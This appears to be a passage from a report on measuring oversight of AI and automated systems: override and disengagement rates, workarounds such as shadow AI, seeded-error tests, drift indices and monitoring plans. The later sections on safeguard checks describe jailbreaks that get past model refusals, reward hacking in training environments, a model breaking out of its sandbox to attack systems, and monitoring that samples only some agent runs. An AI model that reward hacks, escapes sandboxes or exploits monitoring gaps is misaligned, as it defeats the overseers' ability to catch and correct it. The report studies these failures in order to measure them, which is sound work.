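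The company's figures for its own staff are a little more informative, because they cover results as well as interventions. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled. If the success rate had fallen, the drop in interventions would have looked as if staff were neglecting oversight. But an agent can complete a task and still act unsafely, for example by deleting something it shouldn't have.

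Approval rates for Claude Code will also cover less and less of what the agent does. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, as Hightower notes, so a classifier decides whether to allow most commands. An approval rate calculated from the remaining prompts would describe the people who kept manual approval and the commands that still required it. Companies that use the agent should also log the classifier's decisions and check a sample of the commands it allowed.

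### Disengagements of self-driving cars

Outsiders have used an override rate to rank companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads. Since the mid-2010s, these companies have sent the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual count of disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual driving. They must report a switch if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take over at once. They also report their mileage, so journalists could easily rank them by miles per disengagement.

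For 2018, the Chinese company Baidu reported 88 disengagements in about 18,000 miles, or one every 206 miles. For 2019, it reported 6 in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. This was a better rate than that of Waymo, Google's sister company, which drove 1.45 million miles in California that year. Baidu's cars may well have improved, but an 88-fold improvement in one year is implausible.

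Takeovers per mile were hard to compare between self-driving car companies, largely because each company decided for itself which takeovers had been necessary for safety. If a driver braked because a cyclist wobbled, engineers could replay the scene in a simulator, conclude that the car would have coped and leave the event out. Another company might report it. The miles were not comparable either, since a car in a quiet suburb will need less help than one in central San Francisco. Waymo said in 2020 that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its cars could do.

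The ranking also created a dangerous incentive to delay takeovers. A test driver who takes over before it is clear whether the car will stop makes the company's figure worse, while waiting improves it unless there is a crash. As with the two hospital sites, the count is ambiguous because it mixes necessary and unnecessary takeovers and leaves out those that should have happened but didn't.

Once a company removes the driver, nobody is at the wheel to take over. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would replace the annual disengagement reports with reports of more specific events, including failures of the driving system, hard braking and vehicles stuck in the road. Since 2021 federal regulators have also required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In Hopkins's terms, most of these events are failures in use, which are closer to harm than a driver's decision to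 take the wheel. They don't depend on a nervous driver's judgement, but they still need careful definitions, since a car may brake hard because it is driving badly or because a child has run in front of it.

### Measuring whether people catch errors

The simplest remedy is for the hospital to review a random sample of recommendations every month. A pharmacist at each site might work out the correct dose for 50 recommendations that doctors overrode and 100 that they accepted. The pharmacist shouldn't see what the tool recommended or what the doctor did until afterwards, or automation bias could affect the review too. At five minutes each, the 150 reviews would take twelve and a half hours.

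In a sample of 50 overrides from each site, the pharmacist would expect doctors to have been right about 40 times at site A and 5 times at site B. Among the 100 accepted recommendations, about 2 would be wrong at site A and 10 at site B. If the hospital investigated whenever it found 6 or more wrong recommendations that doctors had accepted, it would investigate site B in about 94% of months and site A in fewer than 3%. This is enough to tell the sites apart, but it would measure site A's performance only very roughly, because one sample might contain no accepted errors and the next might contain four.

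A sampled review also can't show whether the tool caused the doctors' mistakes, because it doesn't record what they would have done without it. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest recording the clinician's own judgement before the AI output appears. Suppose site A's doctors did this, and their first answer was right in 180 of the 200 cases where the tool was wrong, but only 160 were right after they saw the recommendation. Assuming that nobody's answer improved, the tool led them to change 20 correct doses to wrong ones, and the other 20 errors would have happened anyway.

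Recording the doctor's judgement first would also reveal the tool's benefits, by showing when it corrected a doctor's wrong dose. But this takes time, and doctors who have to enter 2,000 doses twice will soon type anything to reach the next screen. In an emergency, nobody should have to wait for the recommendation. The hospital could ask for a first answer in a random 5% of non-urgent cases, or 100 a month. It would have to combine several months of data, because only about 10 of each 100 cases would involve a wrong recommendation.

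Seeded errors get around this shortage. A seeded error is a known mistake inserted on purpose to measure how often reviewers catch it. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real bags. The hospital could slip 50 wrong recommendations into a month's work and count how many the doctors reject. If they caught 40, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly

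$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{50}} = 0.80 \pm 0.11$$

or 69% to 91%. Site B's doctors, who catch only 10% of errors, would be expected to reject about 5 of the 50, so even a small test would expose them.

The catch rate also helps estimate how many real errors doctors accept. Suppose reviewers check all 200 of site A's overrides and find that 160 involved wrong recommendations. If doctors catch 80% of errors, the tool must have made about 160 ÷ 0.8 = 200, and doctors accepted the other 40. The ends of the confidence interval give a range of 16 to 72 accepted errors, which is wide but still far below site B's 180.

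This only works if the seeded errors resemble the real ones. If the hospital planted doses of 500 mg in place of 5 mg, doctors would catch far more of them than they would doses that were 30% too high, and the hospital would overestimate their vigilance. The best seeds are probably the tool's own past mistakes, in the same mixture of obvious and subtle ones, though the hospital will have missed a larger share of the subtle ones.

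Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate. With 200 seeds and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 86%. But the doctors would then face 400 wrong recommendations a month instead of 200, which could make them more alert than usual or persuade them that the tool is useless. Spreading the 200 seeds over four months would avoid most of this but delay the result.

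The hospital also has to make sure that a seeded error never reaches a patient. The software should cancel the order as soon as the doctor accepts it, explain that it was a test and show the correct dose. Staff should know in advance that the hospital plants errors, though not when. Managers shouldn't use the results to punish individuals, because if a doctor sees only five seeded errors in a year and misses two, that is far too few to tell whether the doctor was careless or unlucky.

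## Workarounds and unapproved use

A workaround is an unofficial way of getting work done that bypasses the intended procedure or safeguard. Unlike an override, which goes through the intended channel and is recorded, a workaround often leaves no record. Suppose a doctor wants a higher dose than the dosing tool recommends, so they change the patient's weight from 70 kg to 90 kg and run the tool again. The tool then logs its new recommendation as accepted. This makes the override rate look slightly better, and the false weight may affect the dose of the patient's next drug.

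Workarounds often show where a procedure doesn't fit the work. If doctors keep changing patients' weights in a dosing tool, the tool may be handling some group of patients badly. Workarounds also remove safeguards that managers believe are in place, as when doctors get past a dose ceiling by splitting a large dose into two smaller orders.

### What nurses did with barcode scanners

The best-documented precedent comes from hospital barcode systems. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the software warns the nurse if the patient or drug doesn't match the prescription. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, joined one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail, and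 examined a month of logs covering 307,698 drug administrations. They used all these methods because each would have found only some of the workarounds.

The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the patient's barcode. In one, they recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they changed a step or added one of their own. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes and supply cupboards, or wore them on belt rings, so they could scan them without going near the patient. The software would record these scans as correct matches, so a manager reading the log would think the check was working.

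The researchers found 31 probable causes of the workarounds. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some computer carts didn't fit into patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and took the scanner inside, where they couldn't see a warning on the cart's screen. Some labels reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered it. No workaround was malicious, and problems with technology or organisation contributed to all 15 types. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, found that a poor fit between the technology and clinical work could still easily undermine the benefits.

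Barcode scanning had considerable benefits. In one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 mismatch alerts apparently led staff to change what they were doing, a rate of nearly four for every 1,000 times they gave a drug or identified a patient. A nurse who scans a barcode on a belt ring loses much of the protection against treating the wrong patient.

The study's best-known figures are that nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of drug administrations and 4.2% of patient identifications. These figures count the times when a nurse continued without a confirming scan and gave a codable reason. Koppel and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of how often workarounds happened. Scans of copied barcodes, for example, aren't counted. The reasons nurses gave were often uninformative. In 77% of the drug overrides, the nurse reported that the barcode wouldn't scan but not whether the barcode,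 the scanner or something else was at fault.

### A rate from direct observation

Dutch researchers later measured workarounds by watching nurses. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017) describes their plan for "disguised observation" at four hospitals. Trained pharmacy students would accompany nurses on their rounds, supposedly to monitor how the ward's medication distribution system performed. The nurses would know that the students were watching but not exactly what they were recording. The students would then compare what they had seen with the ward's written procedures.

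*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports that observers found at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 drug administrations, or 62.7%. An earlier paper on the same data gives 66%. The researchers had assumed a rate of 8% when they set their sample size. The hospitals and systems differed from those behind the American figure of 10.3%, and an observer can see workarounds that never reach an override log, so the gap doesn't show that Dutch nurses were more careless.

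Workload had the strongest link with workarounds. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with at least six patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer. They were 3.6 times as high on the evening round as in the early morning. Nurses' experience made no significant difference, so retraining new nurses would probably have achieved little. A rising workaround rate may therefore be an early sign that a ward needs more staff.

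*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018) reports that the odds of a drug error were about three times as high when nurses used workarounds. Most of the errors (78%) were missed doses, and 6% were wrong doses. Some of the link may be due to workload, because an overstretched nurse is more likely both to skip a scan and to forget a dose. The team planned to adjust for the time of day, the type of ward and the number of drugs, but not for the number of patients per nurse.

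Workaround rates also depend on local rules. One of the Dutch hospitals told nurses to leave a sleeping patient's drug at the bedside, record it as given and check at 2 a.m. Koppel and colleagues counted recording a drug before the patient had taken it as a workaround. A hospital could therefore lower its workaround rate by rewriting its procedures, even if ward staff worked as before. This makes comparisons between organisations unreliable, but a hospital can still track one ward's rate over time if it keeps the same definition.

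### Staff using unapproved AI tools

The most thoroughly surveyed AI workaround is the use of tools that an organisation hasn't approved, often called "shadow AI". *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. These figures suggest that managers don't know about much of the AI use in their organisations. But they don't show how dangerous that use is, because someone who checks the grammar of a public notice with a banned chatbot breaks the same rule as someone who pastes in a patient's records.

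In a 2025 survey of 1,005 British general practitioners (GPs), 25% said they used generative AI in clinical practice, according to *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. Of these users, 71% used ChatGPT, and about 27% (7% of all the GPs surveyed) used generative AI to suggest possible diagnoses.

It's hard to say how much of this use was unapproved. Only 3% of the GPs said their employer had banned generative AI, while 85% said it had neither encouraged nor discouraged it. If "unapproved" means breaking an employer's rule, most of the use probably doesn't count. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, use a stricter standard based on EU law, which requires AI tools for clinical purposes to pass a conformity assessment. ChatGPT hasn't passed one, so its clinical use is unauthorised even if the employer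 has no objection. Their study analyses Swedish doctors' written reasons for using such tools, so it doesn't provide a rate to compare with the British one.

Surveys by companies with something to sell need more caution. In December 2025, 518 people at hospitals and health systems answered a survey for Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells a clinical reference tool. Of these, 40% said they had encountered unauthorised AI tools at work and nearly 20% had used them. In its announcement, the company tells clinicians to use only "purpose-built" AI, which it offers. Just over half of the respondents were administrators, so the overall rates may not describe the people who treat patients.

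Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports a much higher figure from the same survey. That figure seems to combine people who had used a tool with people who had only come across one. If one doctor on a ward of 20 people uses ChatGPT openly, all 20 could truthfully say they had encountered or used it, although only 5% had used it.

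Survey results also depend on the period a question covers. In a market research survey of 136 front-line health workers, 58% had used a general AI tool for work in the past month, but only 39% used one at least weekly, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*. The tools included Microsoft's Copilot, which some employers may have approved. Even if the 136 were a random sample, the 58% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

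### False inputs, unread drafts and disabled prompts

There is much less evidence about other AI workarounds, and there seem to be no reliable published rates for any of them. The barcode study does show that people worked around an older technology in similar ways.

A nurse who scans a copied wristband is giving the software a false input to get the result they want. Someone using an AI tool could do the same by entering a false weight, overstating a symptom or describing a risky request more vaguely. The hospital could look for patients whose recorded weight changed shortly before a recommendation and changed back soon afterwards. Some of these changes would be corrected typing mistakes, so a pharmacist would need to check a sample.

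The barcode researchers also found nurses giving a "pro forma" second confirmation for high-risk drugs without reviewing them. The AI equivalent is a doctor who signs an AI-drafted letter without reading it. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally responsible but cannot in practice exercise independent judgement, perhaps because there is too little time. They suggest tracking the average review time and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch.

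An average review time can hide drafts that doctors signed without reading. A doctor who spends four minutes on half of the drafts and two seconds on the others averages about two minutes, which looks careful. A better measure is the share of drafts that doctors sign faster than anyone could read them. Reading a 300-word letter takes about a minute, so a signature after five seconds is strong evidence that the doctor didn't read it. A long review time, such as ten minutes, is much weaker evidence of reading, because the doctor may have left the letter open while doing something else.

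Nurses who worried about waking patients sometimes muted the scanner's alarms, much as a programmer might switch off an AI agent's requests for approval. Many agents have an official setting for this, so using it is a workaround only if the employer requires a person to approve each action. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, but this isn't a workaround rate because it doesn't account for employers' rules. An employer could better estimate its workaround rate by comparing the agent settings on its computers with its policy.

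### Ways of measuring workarounds

Log patterns are easy to collect and cover every shift. The hospital could search for two orders of the same drug for the same patient placed within a few minutes of each other, which might mean a doctor split a dose to get past the ceiling. It could also count visits to public chatbots from its network. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents a detector for unapproved AI agents on company computers. But an employer's logs won't show a doctor using a chatbot on a personal phone with mobile data. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) points out that AI features inside approved software are also hard to see and audit.

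Direct observation can catch a nurse scanning a doorframe, but it may still underestimate how often workarounds happen. Koppel and colleagues expected nurses to follow the rules more closely while being watched, which would have reduced the number of workarounds they saw. They also say they could have missed workarounds that staff had come to regard as "best practices". Observation is less useful for AI, because an observer may not be able to tell whether a doctor who is typing has entered the patient's true weight, or whether the doctor has read the draft on the screen.

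Interviews are better at revealing why people use workarounds. For example, a doctor could explain that the tool recommends too little for very heavy patients. But a few dozen interviews can't show how common a workaround is, and people won't mention a habit they no longer think of as unusual. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies, most of which used more than one method, usually including both interviews and observation.

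Anonymous surveys can reach far more people, including those who use personal phones. Their answers depend on memory, on the wording of the question and on whether people believe the survey is really anonymous. A technique called randomised response gives them a better reason to be honest. Each doctor secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If a share $p$ of doctors use the workaround, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

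$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p}{2}$$

If 60% answer "yes", the estimate of $p$ is 20%. However, the coin adds a lot of noise. With 1,000 doctors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 26%, but with 50 it would run from zero to about 47%. The method therefore suits a national survey much better than a single hospital.

The choice of denominator can change the result more than the method of counting. Suppose the dose ceiling blocks 25 orders in a month, and doctors get past it 20 times by splitting the dose. The splits involve 20 different patients and 10 of the hospital's 50 doctors. The tool makes its usual 2,000 recommendations, four for each of 500 patients.

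| Counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 split doses | 2,000 recommendations | 1% |
| 20 patients with a split dose | 500 patients | 4% |
| 10 doctors who split a dose | 50 doctors | 20% |
| 20 split doses | 25 blocked orders | 80% |

A manager who saw only the 1% might ignore the problem. The 80% is more useful for judging the ceiling, because it covers only the occasions when a doctor wanted to exceed it. The software could still block every excessive dose in the weekly test, because the testers wouldn't split a blocked dose and try again.

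The 20% figure is the most comparable with surveys of unapproved AI use, which count people rather than uses. Someone who consulted ChatGPT once counts the same as someone who consults it for every patient. If the share of users stayed at 25% while each user's consultations doubled, the number of patients exposed would probably rise a lot, but the survey result would not change.

### Workarounds that help patients

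Some researchers argue that workarounds are often skilled adaptations that keep people safe, rather than failures, and that an organisation that eliminated them would become more dangerous. Procedures can't anticipate everything. For example, a nurse who waits for a scanner to restart while a patient urgently needs a drug may do more harm than one who gives the drug unscanned.

Some of the studies that Debono and colleagues reviewed describe nurses using workarounds to compensate for poor design or missing procedures. In one prescribing system, orders to start and stop a drug looked very similar, so nurses stamped "STOP" on the paper chart to tell them apart. Elsewhere, nurses had no formal handover, so they asked colleagues which patients were likely to fall. The review, published in 2013, found no study that had measured a safety benefit from workarounds, although some researchers had suggested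 one. The lack of measurements doesn't show that there were no benefits.

Unapproved AI use can be an adaptation too. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes the experience of blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used AI at companies that banned it. One explained that searching several windows for a chat message was impractical while colleagues waited in a meeting. A ban that slightly inconveniences a sighted programmer can make the same job much harder for a blind colleague.

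A workaround that helps its user can still remove an important safeguard, so managers should judge each one by what it removes. The "STOP" stamp removed no safeguard and added a warning. Nurses using the same prescribing system also wrote new drug administration times on paper without entering them in the computer, which left the electronic record wrong for anyone who relied on it. Managers can learn little about danger from a count that treats these two workarounds as equal.

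At the invented hospital, a doctor who splits a dose to get under the ceiling may be right that a very heavy patient needs it. However, the ceiling is there to catch tenfold mistakes, and a doctor who splits doses out of habit could also split a mistaken one. The hospital could let a second doctor authorise a dose above the ceiling and record the reason. The patient would still get the drug after a second check, and the workaround would become an override that the hospital could count.

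The people using the workaround should not make this judgement alone. They see the time they save every day, but a serious injury might happen only once in thousands of uses, and to someone else's patient.

### What punishment does to the measure

If managers punish workarounds, staff have a strong reason to hide them, as they do with near misses. The software professionals said they took care not to leave AI-generated material that could get them into trouble, and one who sometimes supervised others had "turned a blind eye" to AI use. A company that relied on logs or supervisors' reports would have underestimated how much AI its staff were using.

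The British GPs whose employers had banned generative AI reported using it more than other GPs did. This is a reason to doubt that a ban means little use. It doesn't prove that bans encourage use, because only 35 GPs reported a ban and some employers may have introduced one after noticing staff using AI. If the invented hospital blocked chatbots on its network and threatened to discipline anyone who used them, recorded visits could fall to zero while doctors kept using chatbots on their phones.

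Punishing overrides can also produce workarounds. Suppose a hospital disciplined nurses who often reported that a patient's wristband wouldn't scan. The nurses could avoid this by carrying copies of wristbands that always scanned. The override rate would fall, but the nurses would no longer be checking that they had the right patient.

Koppel and colleagues recommend coaching people continually instead of punishing them, and designing procedures so that following them is easier than avoiding them. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies a similar principle from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that reducing operator error requires changing the environment in which people work. For unapproved AI, that could mean providing an approved tool that does what people were using ChatGPT for. In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, Rader and Brownstein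 (2026) argue that health systems need to move faster, because doctors are adopting AI tools before their hospitals can evaluate them.

A hospital can still forbid the most dangerous workarounds, such as entering false weights, and discipline someone who persists after it has fixed the underlying problem. It should keep disciplinary investigations separate from the surveys and observations it uses to estimate rates. If a nurse loses her job over an answer to an anonymous survey, staff will probably report hardly any workarounds in the next one.

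## Routine checks on models and safeguards

Routine checks produce a figure even when nobody notices or reports a problem. For example, if nurses stop reporting near misses because they fear punishment, the hospital can still send an excessive test dose to its prescribing software every Monday and see whether the software blocks it. Routine checks can show whether a safeguard works, whether a hospital's patient population has changed, or whether an AI agent is trying to get out of its test environment. But they cover only what someone has chosen to check, which may not include the next problem.

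### Checks done and failures found

Suppose a hospital group has 40 deployments of AI tools and requires staff to re-test each one every three months. In one quarter, staff re-test 36 on time, and 9 of those fail. The on-time rate of 90% measures the testing activity (Hopkins's Type A), and the failure rate of 25% measures what the testing found (Type B).

Between 9 (22.5%) and 13 (32.5%) of the 40 deployments are faulty, depending on how many of the four overdue ones would fail. The overdue ones may well be worse than average, because a team that expects its tool to fail has a reason to put off the test. If the group reports the whole range, nobody can make the failure rate look better by skipping the tests most likely to go badly.

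"On time" also needs a definition that suits software. Refinery equipment mostly wears out gradually, so a fixed inspection interval makes sense, but an AI tool can change overnight. If the supplier releases a new version every month and the hospital re-tests every quarter, the hospital can be 100% on time while two out of three versions go untested. A better measure is the share of versions that staff tested before doctors started using them.

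Passing a test also doesn't show that the software will block every excessive dose. If it blocks all 60 excessive doses in a weekly check, the share that would get through could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. Sending the same 60 doses the next week would confirm that nothing had broken, but it would not lower this limit, because software that blocked a dose last week will normally block it again. To learn more, the hospital has to send different doses, including doses for children and for newly stocked drugs.

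AI developers publish failure rates for their own safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The company's newest model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone with ten different jailbreaks would get past the model's refusals nearly 60% of the time. (OpenAI also runs separate classifiers to catch what the model fails to refuse.)

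Human judgement can distort a failure rate even when software does the checking. AI developers train models partly in "environments", simulated tasks that reward the model for success. Some environments have faults that let the model earn the reward by cheating, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments then in use as faulty. The faults included broken tasks, wrong settings and openings for reward hacking. The company let each flagged environment back into use only after it had been fixed and recertified.

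Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. If a company counts only the flags that reviewers uphold, hurried reviewers can lower its failure rate without anybody fixing anything. A second person should re-check a sample of the dismissed flags.

There is some evidence that these faults affect safety. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than it had before this training. This makes the share of faulty environments a plausible leading indicator. The experiment doesn't show how much harm a 10% share does, because it used environments chosen for their faults.

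Anthropic also describes a check that quickly found a problem. In February, the company noticed a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign of reward hacking, discarded three days of training and changed the training environments.

### Measuring a change in the patients

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how its outputs relate to the truth. A change in the inputs is much easier to measure. For example, a hospital that uses a system to recommend doses already stores the inputs, and can check them for drift without knowing the right dose for any patient.

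The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check whether today's loan applicants resemble the people on whom they built a credit-scoring model. The hospital divides its patients into groups, such as age bands, and works out the share in each group during a reference period and again this month. For each group, it subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. It then adds up the results:

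$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (\text{new}_i - \text{old}_i)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{new}_i}{\text{old}_i}\right)$$

The difference and the logarithm are both positive when a group's share rises and both negative when it falls, so their product is never negative. A rise in one group therefore can't cancel out a fall in another. The logarithm also gives more weight to changes in small groups. A group that grows from 1% to 6% of patients adds about 0.09, while one that grows from 40% to 45% adds only 0.006.

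Suppose the share of the dosing tool's patients who are over 65 rises from 40% to 55%.

| Group | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 | +0.318 | 0.048 |
| 65 or under | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.288 | 0.043 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.091 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change that somebody should investigate, and above 0.25 means a major change, though some people set the upper threshold at 0.2. The hospital's PSI of 0.09 would not trigger an alarm, even though the tool now serves 275 older patients a month instead of 200. The share of older patients would have to rise to almost 56% for the PSI to reach 0.1, and to about 65% for it to reach 0.25.

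These levels are rules of thumb, and they take no account of how many patients the hospital has. Even if nothing has changed, two samples from the same population will differ a little by chance. For samples that aren't too small, the average PSI from chance alone is roughly

$$(\text{number of groups} - 1)\times\left(\frac{1}{\text{old patients}} + \frac{1}{\text{new patients}}\right)$$

With two groups and 500 patients in each period, this comes to 0.004, and the index would exceed about 0.015 by chance only 5% of the time. The hospital's 0.09 is almost certainly a real change, so staff who follow the customary level would wrongly ignore it. But for a single ward with 100 patients in each period and ten age bands, the PSI would average about 0.18 with no real change, and it would pass 0.1 in roughly four months out of five.

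### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

The danger to the extra older patients depends on how well the tool works for them. If it got 10% of doses wrong at every age, the hospital would have 200 errors a month both before and after the change, so the drift would do no harm.

Suppose instead that the tool gets 16% of doses wrong for patients over 65 and 6% for everyone else. When 40% of patients are older, its overall error rate is still 10%, or 200 errors in 2,000 recommendations. When 55% are older, the rate rises to 11.5%, or 230 errors. The PSI is 0.09 whether or not the error rate differs by age, so the hospital can't use it to tell whether there are 30 more errors a month or none.

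The tool can also become dangerous while the PSI for age stays at zero, because the cause may not involve any change in the patients. The supplier might release a bad update, or the hospital might switch to a version of a drug that the body absorbs more easily. The switch would lower the right dose, but the tool would keep recommending doses that are now too high.

Grouping can also hide changes. If many patients aged 66 to 75 were replaced by patients over 85, the share over 65 would stay the same. The hospital could use narrower age bands, but it would then need more patients to limit chance variation. Checking each input separately also misses new combinations. The hospital might have as many older patients and as many very light patients as before, but far more who are both, and a standard dose may be most likely to be too high for them.

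A drift alarm is therefore a reason to check the tool's doses for the group that has grown, and a month without alarms is only weak evidence of safety. This work should fall to someone who looks across many cases, because the doctor at the bedside sees one patient at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. The third layer enforces regulations and contracts. The paper places drift in the systemic layer. In its example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, radiologists review each scan while clinical safety officers watch for drift.

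### When the true answer arrives months later

An accuracy measure compares the tool's outputs with the right answers, so it avoids the guesswork of drift measures. For the dosing tool, a pharmacist can work out a right answer in five minutes. For a tool that reads scans or predicts illness, the right answer may not be known until much later. Accuracy is then a lagging measure of the tool's performance, even if nobody has yet been hurt.

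Breast screening shows how long the wait can be. The MASAI trial in Sweden compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard method of having two people read each scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three published analyses. The researchers could soon report how many cancers each method found, and in the full trial of about 106,000 women, AI support found more (6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0). To learn how many cancers each method had missed, they had to wait for interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. The completed trial reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so AI support was no worse on this measure. Nobody yet knows whether it changed the number of deaths.

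A hospital using such a tool would face the same wait for each month's accuracy figure. Suppose it takes a year to find most missed cancers and the tool gets worse in January. The hospital would not have a full accuracy figure for January until the following January, after the tool had read another eleven months of scans. Like a harm count, an earlier, partial figure would be misleading because it would include the false alarms but leave out most missed cancers.

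In the meantime, organisations use proxies. The simplest is output drift, a change in how often the tool gives each result. If the share of scans that the tool marks as suspicious falls from 6% to 3% in a month, it may be missing half the cancers, or the hospital may have started screening younger women, who are less likely to have cancer. The hospital can calculate this share on the same day and measure the drift with the population stability index (PSI), using the tool's outputs as the groups.

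Another option is to ask experts to re-read a random sample of scans. This measures how often the tool agrees with the experts, who can also be wrong. If both miss a faint tumour, the check won't detect the error.

An early result in the patient can also stand in for a later one, though it can improve much more than the outcome that matters. For warfarin, an older blood thinner, a blood test within days shows whether the dose is too strong or too weak, perhaps months before a stroke would. For colonoscopy, the early result is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, AI assistance raised this share from 40.4% to 54.8%. But the gain was mostly in small adenomas, which are less likely to become cancers, and the trial did not measure how many patients later developed cancer.

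Even when outcomes are known quickly, someone needs to check the model's predictions against them. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that usually shows itself within days. The model had a 0.63 chance of rating a random patient who developed sepsis as riskier than a random patient who didn't, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. According to Sánchez, routine use had not revealed the problem. A single evaluation can't show whether the model had become less accurate or had never worked well there. To find out, a hospital would also need a score from the model's first month of use.

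Successful treatment can also distort measures of a model's accuracy. If a sepsis model gives a correct warning and a doctor treats the patient in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the records will show a false alarm. The model will therefore look less accurate as staff respond better to its warnings.

### How hospitals choose what to check

Stanford Health Care, a hospital network in California, writes a monitoring plan for each AI system. The plan specifies which measures to collect, when to review them, who has to act if they change and what that person should do. Three kinds of measure track whether the system is running properly, whether its outputs are still accurate, and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. The first kind is easy to overlook, but a dosing tool may fail much more suddenly when a change to another computer system cuts off its kidney test results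 than when its patients gradually get older.

The University of California, San Francisco describes in *IMPACC Monitoring* how it chose its measures for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Staff first collected measures from earlier studies and sorted them by topic. A panel of clinicians, data scientists, AI officers and researchers then rated each measure from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility, and could add others. A measure went forward if it scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility. Smaller groups worked out which records to sample and how to analyse them, and the full group approved the final list before the scribes went into use across the system.

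Agreeing on the measures before the launch gives the hospital a baseline and stops anybody from picking the flattering measures afterwards. However, the feasibility cut-off would exclude a measure that scored 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility, and the measures that track harm most directly are often the hardest to collect. For example, comparing a sample of draft notes with recordings of the consultations would reveal invented symptoms, but it takes time and needs patients' consent. Counting how many doctors use the scribe is easy but doesn't detect errors. UCSF shares its final list only on request, so its web page doesn't show which measures the cut-off removed.

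Neither hospital's published description includes a false-alarm rate for the monitoring itself. That rate would be useful because false alarms add up quickly. If the invented hospital tracked 20 inputs to its dosing tool and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, it would get one false alarm a month on average, and at least one in about 64% of months if the inputs varied independently. A network with 100 such tools would get about 100 a month. Staff would soon start ignoring drift alarms, as doctors often ignore medication alerts.

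### How much of their agents' activity developers monitor

AI developers can record everything their agents write and do, but until the summer of 2026 they did not check all of it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from the others afterwards.

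Sampling works well for common problems and badly for rare ones. If three runs out of 141,000 contained a break-in, a random 5% sample would include at least one of them only about 14% of the time. (Anthropic has not said how large its samples were.)

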